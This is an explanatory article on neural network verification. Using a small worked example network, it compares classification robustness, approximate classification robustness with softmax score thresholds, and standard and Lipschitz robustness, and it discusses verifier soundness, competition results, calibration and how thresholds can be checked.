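# Approximate classification robustness and input constraints in neural network verification

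## What does a neural network verifier prove about a classifier?

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes has approximate classification robustness at a given input if its score for the correct class stays at or above a chosen threshold for every input within a small distance. Testing cannot establish this, because even a tiny neighbourhood contains far more inputs than anyone could try. Neural network verification attempts to prove such properties using programs, called verifiers, that analyse whole sets of inputs at once. A verifier's proof applies only to the specified set. Narrowing that set with extra conditions, known as input constraints, usually makes the proof easier.

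Interest in these proofs grew out of work in 2013 by Christian Szegedy and co-authors, who showed that accurate image classifiers can change their answer after alterations a person would barely notice. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of networks, gives the standard example, in which a network correctly labels a handwritten 0 with high confidence, then labels the same image as a 5 after a faint perturbation. High accuracy on a test set does not reveal this problem. According to Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), robustness has since become the most-studied correctness property of neural networks, partly because it is so generic. It is easy to specify that a small change to an image should not change its label, even though nobody can define mathematically what makes an image a picture of a cat.

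### Logits, scores and a small network

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one number, called a *logit*, for each class. The network's answer is the class with the largest logit, which is selected by the *argmax* operation. Between input and output, the network alternates weighted sums with a simple non-linear step, most often the *rectified linear unit*, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

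The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs (x1 and x2), two ReLU neurons (h1 and h2), and two classes (A and B).

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 0.1)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.2)

logit of A = 10·h1 + 2·h2 − 1

logit of B = 0

For the input (0.05, 0.5), whose correct class is A, h1 is 0.15 and h2 is 0.3, so the logit of A is 1.5 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.1. The *margin*, meaning the logit of the correct class minus the logit of another class, is also 1.1. It is positive, so the network classifies the input as A.

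Many classifiers add a last step, *softmax*, which turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The softmax score of a class is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. For A in the example, that is e^1.1 / (e^1.1 + e^0), or about 0.75. People often read this score as a probability, but the formula doesn't ensure that a network is right 75% of the time when its score is 0.75. Softmax preserves order, so a class with a larger logit always has a larger score. The logits alone therefore determine the winning class, and softmax is needed only when the size of the winning score matters.

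### Classification robustness

Robustness needs a notion of distance. Under the *maximum norm*, the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate. All inputs within distance ε of a given input x̂ make up the *ε-ball*, which under this norm is really a box, since each coordinate may move by up to ε independently of the others. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, define *classification robustness* (CR) for a network N, an input x̂ and its correct class y as follows:

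CR(ε, x̂): for all x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε, then argmax N(x) = y

CR requires the logit of the correct class y to exceed every other logit everywhere in the ball. It is defined for one input at a time, so a result for a whole dataset counts the data points where CR holds. A network that misclassifies x̂ fails CR there, even if it predicts the same wrong class throughout the ball. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, defines a separate property that holds if the network predicts the same class throughout the ball, whether or not that class is correct.

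An ε-ball often includes points that are not possible inputs. For example, if pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, lowering a pixel already at 0 gives a value that no image can have. Vehicle's tutorial therefore requires the perturbation to stay within ε and every pixel of the perturbed image to stay between 0 and 1.

We can do the same for the small network. Let ε be 0.2 and let both inputs lie in [0, 1]. The ball alone allows x1 from −0.15 to 0.25 and x2 from 0.3 to 0.7. The input range narrows x1 to [0, 0.25] and leaves x2 unchanged. The logit of A never decreases when either input increases, so the margin is smallest at the corner where both inputs are lowest, (0, 0.3). There h1 and h2 are both 0.1 and the margin is 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.2, so CR holds on the set. The softmax score at that corner is only about 0.55, which is enough for CR but would fail a score threshold of, say, 0.6.

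### From a claim about all inputs to a search for one

A verification query consists of the network, a *precondition* on its inputs and a *postcondition* on its outputs. In the example, the precondition is that x1 lies in [0, 0.25] and x2 in [0.3, 0.7], and the postcondition is that the logit of A exceeds the logit of B. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) state the general problem as deciding whether the network's output satisfies the postcondition for every input x that satisfies the precondition.

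Verifiers look for a *counterexample*, an input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition. If none exists, the claim is true of every input in the set. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) stress in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that a proof must rule out counterexamples, so an attack that tries many inputs and fails does not prove the claim.

This reversal is built into the file format of the field's annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, and can confuse newcomers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a specification there describes the counterexample. A verdict of "unsatisfiable" therefore means that no input fits the description, so the property holds. With more than two classes, the description needs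 a clause for each class that might score higher than the correct one. Vehicle's tutorial splits the work the same way for handwritten digits, and its sample output shows nine completed queries for each image, one for every wrong digit.

The method that needs the least computation to rule out infinitely many inputs is to compute bounds. The verifier starts with the limits on the inputs and works out limits on each neuron, layer by layer, through to the output. In the small network, x1 + 0.1 lies between 0.1 and 0.35, and x2 − 0.2 lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both neurons are therefore at least 0.1, and the logit of A is at least 0.2. A positive lower bound on the margin completes the proof, and the verifier doesn't need to run the network on any individual input.

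The bound happens to be exact in this case. Bunel and colleagues use a different toy network on which simple bounds fail. With inputs u and v between −2 and 2, its output is −ReLU(u + v) − ReLU(−u − v), and the task is to prove that the output always exceeds −5. Each ReLU can reach 4, so layer-by-layer bounds give a minimum of −8, which is too low to prove the claim. But the two ReLUs can never be positive together, so the true minimum is −4 and the claim is correct.

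A verifier that stops there and returns "unknown" is *incomplete*, meaning it may fail to prove a true claim. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) accept this limitation in exchange for a method that yields a valid bound whenever the user stops it. A *complete* verifier settles every query, given enough time, usually by *branch and bound*. It splits the problem into cases, computes bounds in each, drops the cases where the bound proves the claim, and splits the others again. On the toy network, one split is enough. If u + v is at least 0, the second ReLU outputs zero and the output is at least −4. If u + v is at most 0, the first ReLU outputs zero and the same bound follows.

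That split fixed the sign of a ReLU's input, which was useful only because the input could be positive or negative within the set. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) and most other recent work call such a neuron *unstable*. A ReLU whose input is positive over the whole set copies it, and one whose input is never positive outputs zero, so neither needs to be split. Both neurons in the small example have positive inputs throughout the set, so the network is a single linear function there and needs no splits. With k unstable neurons, a verifier may have to examine up to 2^k combinations of signs, although good bounds can eliminate large groups of them early.

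No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A yes answer can be confirmed with a short certificate, but no known algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time for every instance. Guy Katz and co-authors presented this result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. The original argument was to guess a suitable input and check it, but it did not establish that some suitable input is short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs pass their input through and which output zero, which leaves a linear program that computers can solve efficiently. They also show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, but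 NP-hard if that number can grow, even with a single hidden layer.

CR is the complementary problem, since it holds exactly when no counterexample exists. Wurm shows that for ReLU networks and the maximum norm it belongs to co-NP, the class of problems in which a *no* answer has a short certificate. Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, but a proof that none exists may have to account for every combination of unstable neurons.

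Practical tools do far better than the 2^k worst case suggests. Ladner and colleagues report that the best performers in 2026 were again tools that combine branch and bound with fast bound computations on graphics processors. But even the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, left some queries unresolved. In one set of their results, it had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers, all trained specifically to make such proofs feasible. It ran out of time on 2,994 queries overall, and on 14% of those for one of the networks. A timeout leaves the query undecided and is not evidence that a counterexample exists.

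### Two questions behind the word "sound"

A verifier is *sound* if whatever it reports as proved is true of the stated precondition and postcondition. A sound proof doesn't guarantee that the network is safe to use, because the precondition may leave out inputs that matter.

The mathematics behind the leading methods is solid, but the programs that implement them have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result and solved 3,164 instances. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 and solved 2,637, while Agate, an early prototype, had 955 incorrect results. Some of these may not be false proofs, because the counts also include cases in which a tool reported a violation but supplied no valid counterexample. The counts could also miss some false proofs, because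 the organisers rarely know the right answer in advance and a false proof normally comes to light only if another tool produces a counterexample.

To close that gap, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks to misclassify inputs they had chosen beforehand, while making those inputs hard for standard attacks to find. Any verifier that reports robustness around one of the 206 planted counterexamples is wrong, and no second tool is needed to show it. The benchmark exposed bugs in the well-established verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Anyone relying on a single proof therefore has reason to want a second tool or, better, a proof that an independent and much simpler program can check. Marabou can already produce such proofs, according to Cordeiro and colleagues.

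Judging whether an answer is correct also requires applying the precondition exactly. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because a property can hold on the stated set but fail on a slightly larger one, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the precondition exactly.

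The second question is harder, and no verifier can answer it. Ideally, a precondition would describe the inputs that the network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set, and that people usually substitute small regions around the training examples. An ε-ball is one such region, and it can be too wide or too narrow. A precondition that is too wide includes points that never occur. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input with two possible values, Yes and No, encoded as 0 and 1. Treating the two values as separate cases takes a lot of computation, so engineers commonly let the verifier consider every number in between, and it may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither Yes nor No. This can cause a false alarm or a failed proof, but any proof that succeeds still covers both real values.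 A precondition that is too narrow is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed while leaving out inputs that the network will receive. Albarghouthi is among those who think that specification is harder than verification, and this is a large part of the reason.

The verified network can also differ from the deployed one. Many verifiers model the network with exact real-number arithmetic, while the deployed program rounds at every step. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found inputs for which the rounded network violates a property proved for the exact one.

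The proof in the small example depends on restricting x1 to the range [0, 1]. If x1 is the brightness of a pixel, this excludes no value that could occur. But suppose x1 is a sensor reading that sometimes drifts to −0.1. The proof is still correct, but its precondition excludes the drifted reading, and the network classifies (−0.1, 0.5) as B even though that point is well within the ε-ball.

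## What does approximate classification robustness require?

The small network's softmax score of 0.55 for class A at the corner (0, 0.3) is enough for classification robustness (CR). *Approximate classification robustness* (ACR) puts a floor under the score. Write f(x)_c for the softmax score of the correct class c at input x, and let the threshold η be a number between 0 and 1. Casadio and colleagues define the property at an input x̂ as follows:

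ACR(ε, η, x̂): for all x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε, then f(x)_c ≥ η

The formula does not include the scores of the other classes. The input x̂ lies in its own ε-ball, so ACR fails if the network gives the correct class a score below η on x̂ itself. To check ACR, it is enough to find the lowest score that the correct class receives anywhere in the set, because ACR holds exactly when that score is at least η.

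In the small network, with x1 limited to [0, 0.25], the lowest score on the set is 0.55, so ACR holds at η = 0.52 and fails at η = 0.6. The counterexample at η = 0.6 is the corner, which the network classifies correctly, so a violation of ACR is not necessarily a misclassification.

### Why a threshold took the place of argmax

ACR began as a condition for training networks. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, and uses the loss's gradient to choose the direction of each adjustment. Argmax outputs a class label, and a very small change to the weights almost never changes that label. If the loss only records whether the label is right, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the label switches between right and wrong, so it can't show which way to adjust the weights.

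A score changes smoothly with the weights, so a threshold on it is much easier to train for. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) turns logical conditions on a network into losses. Its basic rule replaces the condition t ≤ t′ with the loss max(t − t′, 0), which is zero when the condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. For the condition that the score be at least 0.6, the loss at the corner (0, 0.3) is 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05, and any change to the weights that raises the score reduces the loss. One of the paper's training conditions was that the network should give the correct class a high probability for every image within ε of a training image that has valid pixel values. The definition of ACR omits the restriction to valid pixel values.

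Casadio and colleagues took this condition from DL2 and named it *approximate classification robustness* in the first version of their paper, from April 2021. They renamed it *strong classification robustness* in the 2022 conference version, and Vehicle's tutorial uses the later name.

CR can be written as a DL2 loss, although their explanation for the threshold is that it cannot, because argmax is not differentiable. The network chooses class y when y scores higher than every other class, and DL2 can express comparisons between scores. The resulting loss adds up max(0, score of i − score of y) over every wrong class i, with a small penalty for ties, and it has a useful gradient whenever a wrong class is ahead. Fischer and colleagues use this translation in the part of DL2 that searches for inputs, where a user can require that the network assign a given class. They do not mention argmax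 as a reason for the threshold in their training condition. The threshold was a choice that makes the loss simpler, with one term instead of nine for handwritten digits, and also requires the network to be somewhat confident.

### What was the threshold of 0.52 compared with?

Casadio and colleagues report that DL2 used η = 0.52 and adopt the same value. They treat it as a threshold on a probability, which is the natural reading for a number just above one half. In the DL2 paper, however, Fischer and colleagues require the *logarithm* of the probability to exceed a threshold δ, for numerical stability, and list δ = 0.52 among their training settings. No network could meet that condition as written, because a probability is at most 1 and its logarithm is therefore at most 0. Yet they report that their trained network met it on 99.96% of MNIST test images, and on almost as many in two other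 datasets, based on failed attacks rather than proofs. The formula or the setting must differ from what they ran.

There are at least three ways to repair it, and the small network shows that the choice matters:

| Reading of 0.52 | Condition on the score or logit of A | Lowest value on the set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the probability | score ≥ 0.52 | 0.55 | holds |
| Missing minus sign, log-probability ≥ −0.52 | score ≥ 0.595 | 0.55 | fails |
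| Threshold on the logit | logit ≥ 0.52 | 0.2 | fails |

The third reading has some support, because elsewhere in the paper Fischer and colleagues illustrate their method with a threshold on the logit of the correct class. A logit threshold is a much weaker basis for a robustness claim. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves all scores and decisions unchanged but raises the correct class's logit above almost any threshold. If the correct class has a logit of 0.6 and another class has a logit of 3, the correct class passes a threshold of 0.52 even though the network misclassifies the input.

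The experiments of Casadio and colleagues have the same problem. Their theory assumes a softmax layer, but the verifier they used, Marabou, could not handle softmax, so their networks limit each output to the range from −100 to 100. Those outputs don't add up to 1, so an output of 0.52 doesn't determine which class scores highest.

### When does ACR imply CR?

With softmax scores and a threshold η above 0.5, ACR implies CR. Softmax scores are positive and add up to 1, so if the correct class scores at least η at some input, the other classes share at most 1 − η, which is less than 0.5. None of them can reach the correct class's score, so the network classifies the input correctly. ACR requires the correct class to score at least η at every input in the set, so the network classifies every input in the set correctly, as CR requires.

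Satisfying CR does not guarantee satisfying ACR with a threshold above 0.5. If a network gives three classes scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first class is correct, then its output satisfies CR because the correct class has the highest score. But the output violates ACR at every threshold above 0.5, because the correct class scores only 0.40.

At lower thresholds, ACR no longer implies CR either. If η is 0.4 and the scores are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, with the first class correct again, the correct class clears the threshold but the network predicts the second class. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend only values of η above 0.5.

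The relationship between CR and ACR depends on the number of classes. In a network with n classes, the highest score is always at least 1/n because the scores add up to 1. CR therefore implies ACR if η is at most 1/n. If η is between 1/n and 0.5, neither property implies the other. This range is 0.1 to 0.5 for ten digits and 0.001 to 0.5 for a thousand classes. A network with a thousand classes can classify an input correctly with a score of 0.3 and a runner-up at 0.02, but fail ACR with η = 0.52.

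With two classes, the range disappears and a threshold of 0.5 is the decision rule, except for ties. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) uses a two-class classifier with a single output, which assigns one class below 0.5 and the other at 0.5 or above. To prove that the class stays the same throughout an ε-ball, it is enough to compute bounds on that output and check that both lie on the same side of 0.5.

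A user who needs a threshold below 0.5 can require both properties, as some search queries in DL2 do. These queries require that the network classify the input as c and, separately, that the probability of c exceed 0.3.

### In what sense is it approximate?

When the threshold η is above 0.5, approximate classification robustness (ACR) is somewhat stricter than classification robustness (CR), since every network that satisfies ACR satisfies CR and some networks satisfy only CR. The word "approximate" could wrongly suggest a version of CR that allows a few exceptions. Casadio and colleagues describe ACR as an over-approximation of CR that has a meaningful gradient, and it is approximate in the sense that it replaces CR during training. The later name, "strong", describes ACR better, but it is wrong for thresholds of 0.5 and below, where ACR is not the stronger property.

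Some properties do allow exceptions. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines a network as robust at an input if it classifies more than a share 1 − ε of the surrounding ball correctly, measured by volume. Here ε is the tolerated share of errors, and a separate symbol gives the radius. For the small network, the full ball, without the limit to [0, 1], is a square with an area of 0.16. The network outputs B, or ties, on a strip along the low end of x1 with an area of 0.036, which is 22.5% of the ball. The weakened property therefore holds with a tolerance of 25% and fails with a tolerance of 20%.

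ACR fails on the full ball at every threshold above 0.5 because the ball contains a misclassified input, and any single violation is enough to make it fail.

The stricter condition leaves more true claims about decisions unproved. If someone uses ACR only to establish CR, the best η is barely above 0.5, and 0.52 is a reasonable choice. A higher η has to be justified by what the score means.

### Rescaling the logits

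A change in whether ACR holds may mean very little. Multiplying both logits of the small network by 3 leaves the logit of B at 0 and raises the logit of A at the corner (0, 0.3) from 0.2 to 0.6. No logit changes sign, so the network makes the same decision on every input. However, the lowest score on the set rises from 0.55 to 0.646, so ACR at 0.6, which failed before, now holds.

The network is no more resistant to perturbation than before, because the smallest change to x1 or x2 that flips the decision is the same. Anyone who can edit the last layer can turn a failed proof at 0.6 into a successful one without retraining.

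This works for any network and any threshold below 1. Suppose CR holds on a closed ε-ball. The network's output varies continuously, so the margin over each wrong class has a smallest value on the ball, and that value is positive. Let d be the smallest of these margins. Multiplying all n logits by k multiplies the margins by k, and the score of the correct class is then at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−k·d))

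everywhere in the ball. As k grows, this approaches 1 and passes any threshold below it. In the other direction, if ACR holds at some η above 0.5 after rescaling, the correct class wins everywhere, and it won everywhere before as well. So CR holds exactly when ACR holds for *some* scaling of the logits. What ACR adds to CR is a statement about the scale of the outputs, and the scale is informative only if somebody has tied it to something outside the network.

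*Calibration* is the usual way to do that. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, it should correctly classify about 75% of the inputs to which it gives a winning score near 0.75. *Temperature scaling*, a common method for improving calibration after training, divides every logit by one number, the temperature. This number is chosen so that the scores fit the results on labelled data that the network did not train on. Multiplying the logits by 3 is the same as using a temperature of one third. Temperature scaling changes ACR but not the classifier's decisions, for the reasons above.

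An overconfident network needs a temperature above 1, which lowers its scores. If the small network needed a temperature of 3, its lowest score on the set would fall from 0.55 to 0.517, and ACR at 0.52 would fail too. Calibration therefore has to come before choosing η or running the verifier, and a proof for the uncalibrated network doesn't carry over to the calibrated one.

Calibration gives η a meaning only on average, as the share of correct answers over inputs drawn from some population, usually one that resembles the test data. A verifier looks for the worst input in a small ball, which may be very rare in that population, so a score of 0.6 on that input does not mean that the network has a 60% chance of being right. Verifying a calibrated threshold of 0.6 does show that the worst score in the ball is no lower than the scores of ordinary inputs on which the network is right about 60%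 of the time.

### Standard and Lipschitz robustness

CR and ACR both refer to the correct class. Two other properties that Casadio and colleagues compare with them refer only to how much the output moves. *Standard robustness* (SR) limits the total change:

SR(ε, δ, x̂): for all x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

Here ‖·‖ is a distance between outputs and δ is the largest change allowed. *Lipschitz robustness* (LR) limits the change in proportion to the perturbation, by a constant L:

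LR(ε, L, x̂): for all x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L·|x − x̂|

LR limits the change in output to L times the size of the perturbation. Since the perturbation is never larger than ε, LR implies SR with δ = ε·L. SR doesn't imply LR, because it allows the output to change by the full δ however small the perturbation is. With the values that Casadio and colleagues use, ε = 0.1 and L = 10, LR limits the change to at most 1, while their version of SR permits a change of 10.

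The paper compares SR with CR using two hypothetical images of a handwritten 7. The network gives the first an 85% chance of being a 7 and the second 51%. A perturbation might lower the first score to 83%, or to 45%, which changes the network's answer to 9. A perturbation of the second image might raise its score to 91%, or lower it to 49%, which also changes the answer to 9. The table adds ACR, sets δ at 0.1 and uses the score for 7 as the output.

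| Score for 7, before and after | SR with δ = 0.1 | CR | ACR with η = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | holds | holds | holds |
| 85% → 45% | fails | fails | fails |
| 51% → 91% | fails | holds | fails |
| 51% → 49% | holds | fails | fails |

All three definitions give the same result on the image that the network classifies confidently. On the uncertain image, SR and CR give opposite results both times, and Casadio and colleagues prefer SR's. They regard the jump to 91% as a fault that CR misses, and the small drop to 49% as harmless, which makes CR's failure there a false alarm. ACR is violated in both cases, but because the unperturbed image already scores below 0.52. It does not distinguish an image on which the network is unstable from one on which it is merely unsure.

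Whether SR gives better verdicts depends on how the output is used. If a machine sorts letters by the digit it reads, the change from 51% to 49% sends a letter to the wrong town, while the rise to 91% has no effect. A network can also violate SR by becoming more certain of the right answer. In the small network, the score for A is 0.75 at (0.05, 0.5) and ranges from 0.55 to 0.97 over the set. With δ = 0.21, SR allows the fall to 0.55 but not the rise to 0.97.

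SR and LR also don't require the network to classify inputs correctly. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) make this point about SR in *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*. Casadio and colleagues count this as an advantage in training. A loss can then have separately weighted terms for accuracy and robustness, whereas a loss for ACR mixes the two and penalises a network that is stable but wrong. For someone who wants a guarantee about a classifier, though, this is a serious gap. A network that ignores its input and always returns the same scores satisfies LR with L = 0, but it misclassifies every input outside the class it predicts.

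Casadio and colleagues show that Lipschitz robustness (LR) is stronger than SR, but they say explicitly that neither has a general logical relation to CR or ACR. Flinkow and colleagues cite their paper when calling LR the strongest form of robustness. The preceding example also limits that claim.

A bound on how much the scores can change guarantees the class when the network starts with a large enough margin. If no score can move by more than δ and the correct class starts at η + δ or higher, its score stays at or above η, so SR gives ACR. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) proves a similar result for LR and CR, using logits. Suppose the logit of each class i changes by at most K_i times the size of the perturbation. Within distance ε, the logit of the leading class j can fall by at most K_j·ε, and that of a rival i can rise by at most K_i·ε. If j's lead over every rival i is larger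 than (K_i + K_j)·ε, no perturbation within that distance can change the predicted class. The method builds this test into the network as an extra output, which has the highest logit whenever the lead is too small, so the network returns a class only when it can guarantee it.

In the small network, the logit of A changes by at most 12 times the perturbation under the maximum norm (10 from h1 and 2 from h2), and the logit of B never changes. The lead at (0.05, 0.5) is 1.1. For ε = 0.09, the test requires a lead of more than 1.08, so the network returns A. For ε = 0.2, it requires more than 2.4, so the network returns no class. This is correct for the full ball, which contains misclassified inputs. But the test would give the same result on the smaller set with x1 in [0, 0.25], where CR holds, because it uses only the radius, not the input range.

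Multiplying the logits by 3 makes ACR easier to satisfy but LR on the logits harder, since the smallest workable L rises from 12 to 36. It does not affect CR or the test in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, because in that test the lead and the constants K grow by the same factor.

### Inputs near a decision boundary

Casadio and colleagues advise avoiding both CR and ACR where possible, because they can lead to contradictory requirements. Both forbid any change of class within the ball. This restriction is reasonable only if the true class is also constant within the ball, so anyone who trains or verifies with these properties assumes that the data points lie well away from the boundaries between classes.

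Suppose the correct class at (0.05, 0.5) is A, as before, and the dataset also contains the point (−0.25, 0.5) with correct class B. With ε = 0.2, the two balls overlap where x1 lies between −0.15 and −0.05. CR at the first point requires the network to answer A throughout the overlap, and CR at the second requires it to answer B, so no network can satisfy both. ACR with a threshold above 0.5 is also impossible to satisfy at both points, because the scores for A and B cannot both exceed 0.5 and add up to 1. Training for both requirements therefore gives the network conflicting objectives, and at least one of the two proofs must fail for any network.

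Shrinking ε until the balls no longer meet removes this contradiction, but it doesn't help with an ambiguous image, such as a digit halfway between a 7 and a 9 that the dataset labels as a 7. A score of 51% for 7 is reasonable for that image, yet it fails ACR with a threshold of 0.52. Most datasets record a single label for each input and no measure of doubt, so an engineer can't tell from the labels which points are too ambiguous for this requirement.

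The advice is too broad. Casadio and colleagues say that the assumption about boundaries is usually valid for classification datasets. They also rate CR as the easiest of the four properties to interpret, since it has no parameter beyond ε. SR and ACR each need a second number, δ or η. LR needs a constant that relates distances between images to distances between outputs, and hardly anybody can choose that constant on principle. When the inputs are unambiguous and the system acts on the class alone, CR is the property the user wants to check. Their warning applies more strongly to ACR, because its threshold adds a second way to fail on the inputs where low confidence is appropriate.

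### A threshold that something depends on

The case for ACR is stronger when the score affects what a system does. Many systems act on a classification only if its score is high enough and otherwise pass the input to a person. *RoMA* (2021), which presents a method for measuring robustness, assumes that a safety-critical system will warn its operator when confidence is low. For such a system, η should equal the threshold set in the system's design.

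Suppose the small network hands over every input whose winning score is below 0.6. Four inputs from the full ball show what can happen:

| Input | Answer and score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.5) | A, 0.75 | the system accepts a correct answer |
| (0, 0.3) | A, 0.55 | a person reviews a correct answer |
| (−0.1, 0.5) | B, 0.599 | a person reviews a wrong answer |
| (−0.1, 0.3) | B, 0.69 | the system accepts a wrong answer |

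ACR at 0.6 would rule out everything except the first row, so a proof means that no input in the set leads to a mistake or to a review. CR rules out the last two rows. The definition in *RoMA* counts an error only if the wrong class reaches the confidence threshold, so it rules out the last row alone. If the reviewers are reliable, that weakest condition is already enough for safety. The additional guarantee from ACR concerns the reviews themselves: a small disturbance cannot push an input that the system should handle alone into the queue for a person. This matters when review is slow or expensive, or when the system has to answer before anyone could look. (A confidence threshold can also go into the precondition, which produces a different claim.)

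Rescaling is harmful here. Multiplying the logits by 3 raises the second row's score to 0.646, so the system accepts that correct answer without a review, and ACR at 0.6 now holds on the set where x1 is at least 0. But it also raises the score for B in the third row from 0.599 to 0.769, so the system now accepts the wrong answer for the sensor reading that drifted to −0.1, which used to go to a person for review.

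## How can a verifier check a threshold on a softmax score?

Most verifiers accept only linear conditions on a network's outputs, which compare weighted sums of logits. They can check classification robustness (CR) because "the logit of A exceeds the logit of B" is linear. Approximate classification robustness (ACR) is harder to check because it sets a threshold on a softmax score, which contains an exponential for every class. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes Marabou, the verifier that Casadio and colleagues used, as a toolkit that lets users define arbitrary linear properties. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) wrote that the leading verifiers did not support softmax, and built a linear approximation of it for comparing pairs of inputs.

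Some tools also accept nonlinear conditions. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN proves claims of the form F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, where F can combine any nonlinear functions that the tool supports. For each subproblem in its branch and bound, the tool computes a linear lower bound on F. The proof therefore relies on linear approximations of any exponentials in F, and a user has to know how much precision these approximations can lose.

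### The exact condition

Write z_j for the logit of class j and c for the correct class. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(z_c) gives

score of c = 1 / (1 + sum over all j ≠ c of e^(z_j − z_c))

The exponent z_j − z_c is the margin of c over j with its sign reversed. The score is therefore at least η exactly when

sum over all j ≠ c of e^(z_j − z_c) ≤ (1 − η)/η

For η = 0.52, the right-hand side is about 0.923. This value limits the total contribution of the wrong classes, and each wrong class contributes more as its logit gets closer to that of the correct class.

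With two classes the sum has only one term, and taking logarithms turns the condition into

margin ≥ ln(η/(1 − η))

This is a single linear inequality and is exact. The required margin is 0.080 for η = 0.52 and 0.405 for η = 0.6. The smallest margin of the small network on its input set is 0.2, so ACR holds at 0.52 and fails at 0.6, as before. The verifier needs only the bound on the margin, not the softmax itself.

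### More than two classes

With three or more classes, no single margin determines the softmax score. A margin of 0.1 over one class is enough for a score of 0.52 if all the other classes have much lower logits, but not if several are equally close.

One way to guarantee the threshold is to divide the budget equally. If there are n classes and each of the n − 1 wrong ones uses at most (1 − η)/((n − 1)η), the sum stays within (1 − η)/η. In terms of margins, it is *sufficient* that

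every margin ≥ ln((n − 1)η/(1 − η))

In the other direction, no single term can exceed the whole sum, so it is *necessary* that

every margin ≥ ln(η/(1 − η))

The two requirements differ by ln(n − 1), which is zero for two classes and grows slowly as n increases. The table gives both requirements for η = 0.52, and its last two columns show how far each test can be from the truth.

| Classes | Necessary margin | Sufficient margin | Highest score that can fail the sufficient test | Lowest score that can pass the necessary test |
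|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.684 | 0.351 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 2.28 | 0.907 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 6.99 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With ten classes, the sufficient test can reject an input whose score is about 0.907, far above the threshold, when the input has only one serious rival class. Suppose the margin over that rival is just under 2.28 and the other eight classes have negligible scores. The sum is then about 0.923/9, or 0.103, and the score is 1/1.103, or about 0.907. An image of a 7 that looks slightly like a 9 and like no other digit is close to this case.

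For ten classes, the extra requirement is ln 9, about 2.20, whatever the scale of the logits. The sufficient test is therefore much more conservative for a network whose scores are close together than for one with large margins, where the effect is small.

A practical advantage of the sufficient test is that any verifier for CR can run it. Changing one number in the last layer subtracts 2.28 from the logit of the correct class. Apart from ties, the correct class still has the highest logit after the subtraction exactly when it led every other class by at least 2.28 before.

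### Proofs carry over, but counterexamples may not

If a verifier proves the sufficient condition for every input in the set, ACR holds on the set, so the proof is sound. An input that violates the sufficient condition is only a candidate counterexample to ACR, because its true score may still be above η.

If the small network has a third class, C, with a constant logit of −3, the margin of A at the corner (0, 0.3) is 0.2 over B and 3.2 over C. The sum e^(−0.2) + e^(−3.2) is about 0.860, so the score of A is 0.538 and ACR at 0.52 holds. But the sufficient test for three classes requires a margin of 0.77 over both B and C, so a verifier using that test would report the corner as a violation.

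Running the real network on the reported input, softmax included, exposes the false alarm at the cost of one evaluation. It doesn't usually settle the claim, though. The verifier returns whichever violation of the linear condition it finds first, and a different input in the set may have a score below η. (In this example the corner happens to be the worst input, since both margins are smallest there.)

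A second query can look for real violations by checking the necessary condition that every margin is at least 0.08. Any input that fails this condition has a score below 0.52 and therefore disproves ACR. If the verifier refutes the sufficient condition but proves the necessary one, ACR remains undecided until someone confirms a violation by replaying an input through the network or finds a finer test.

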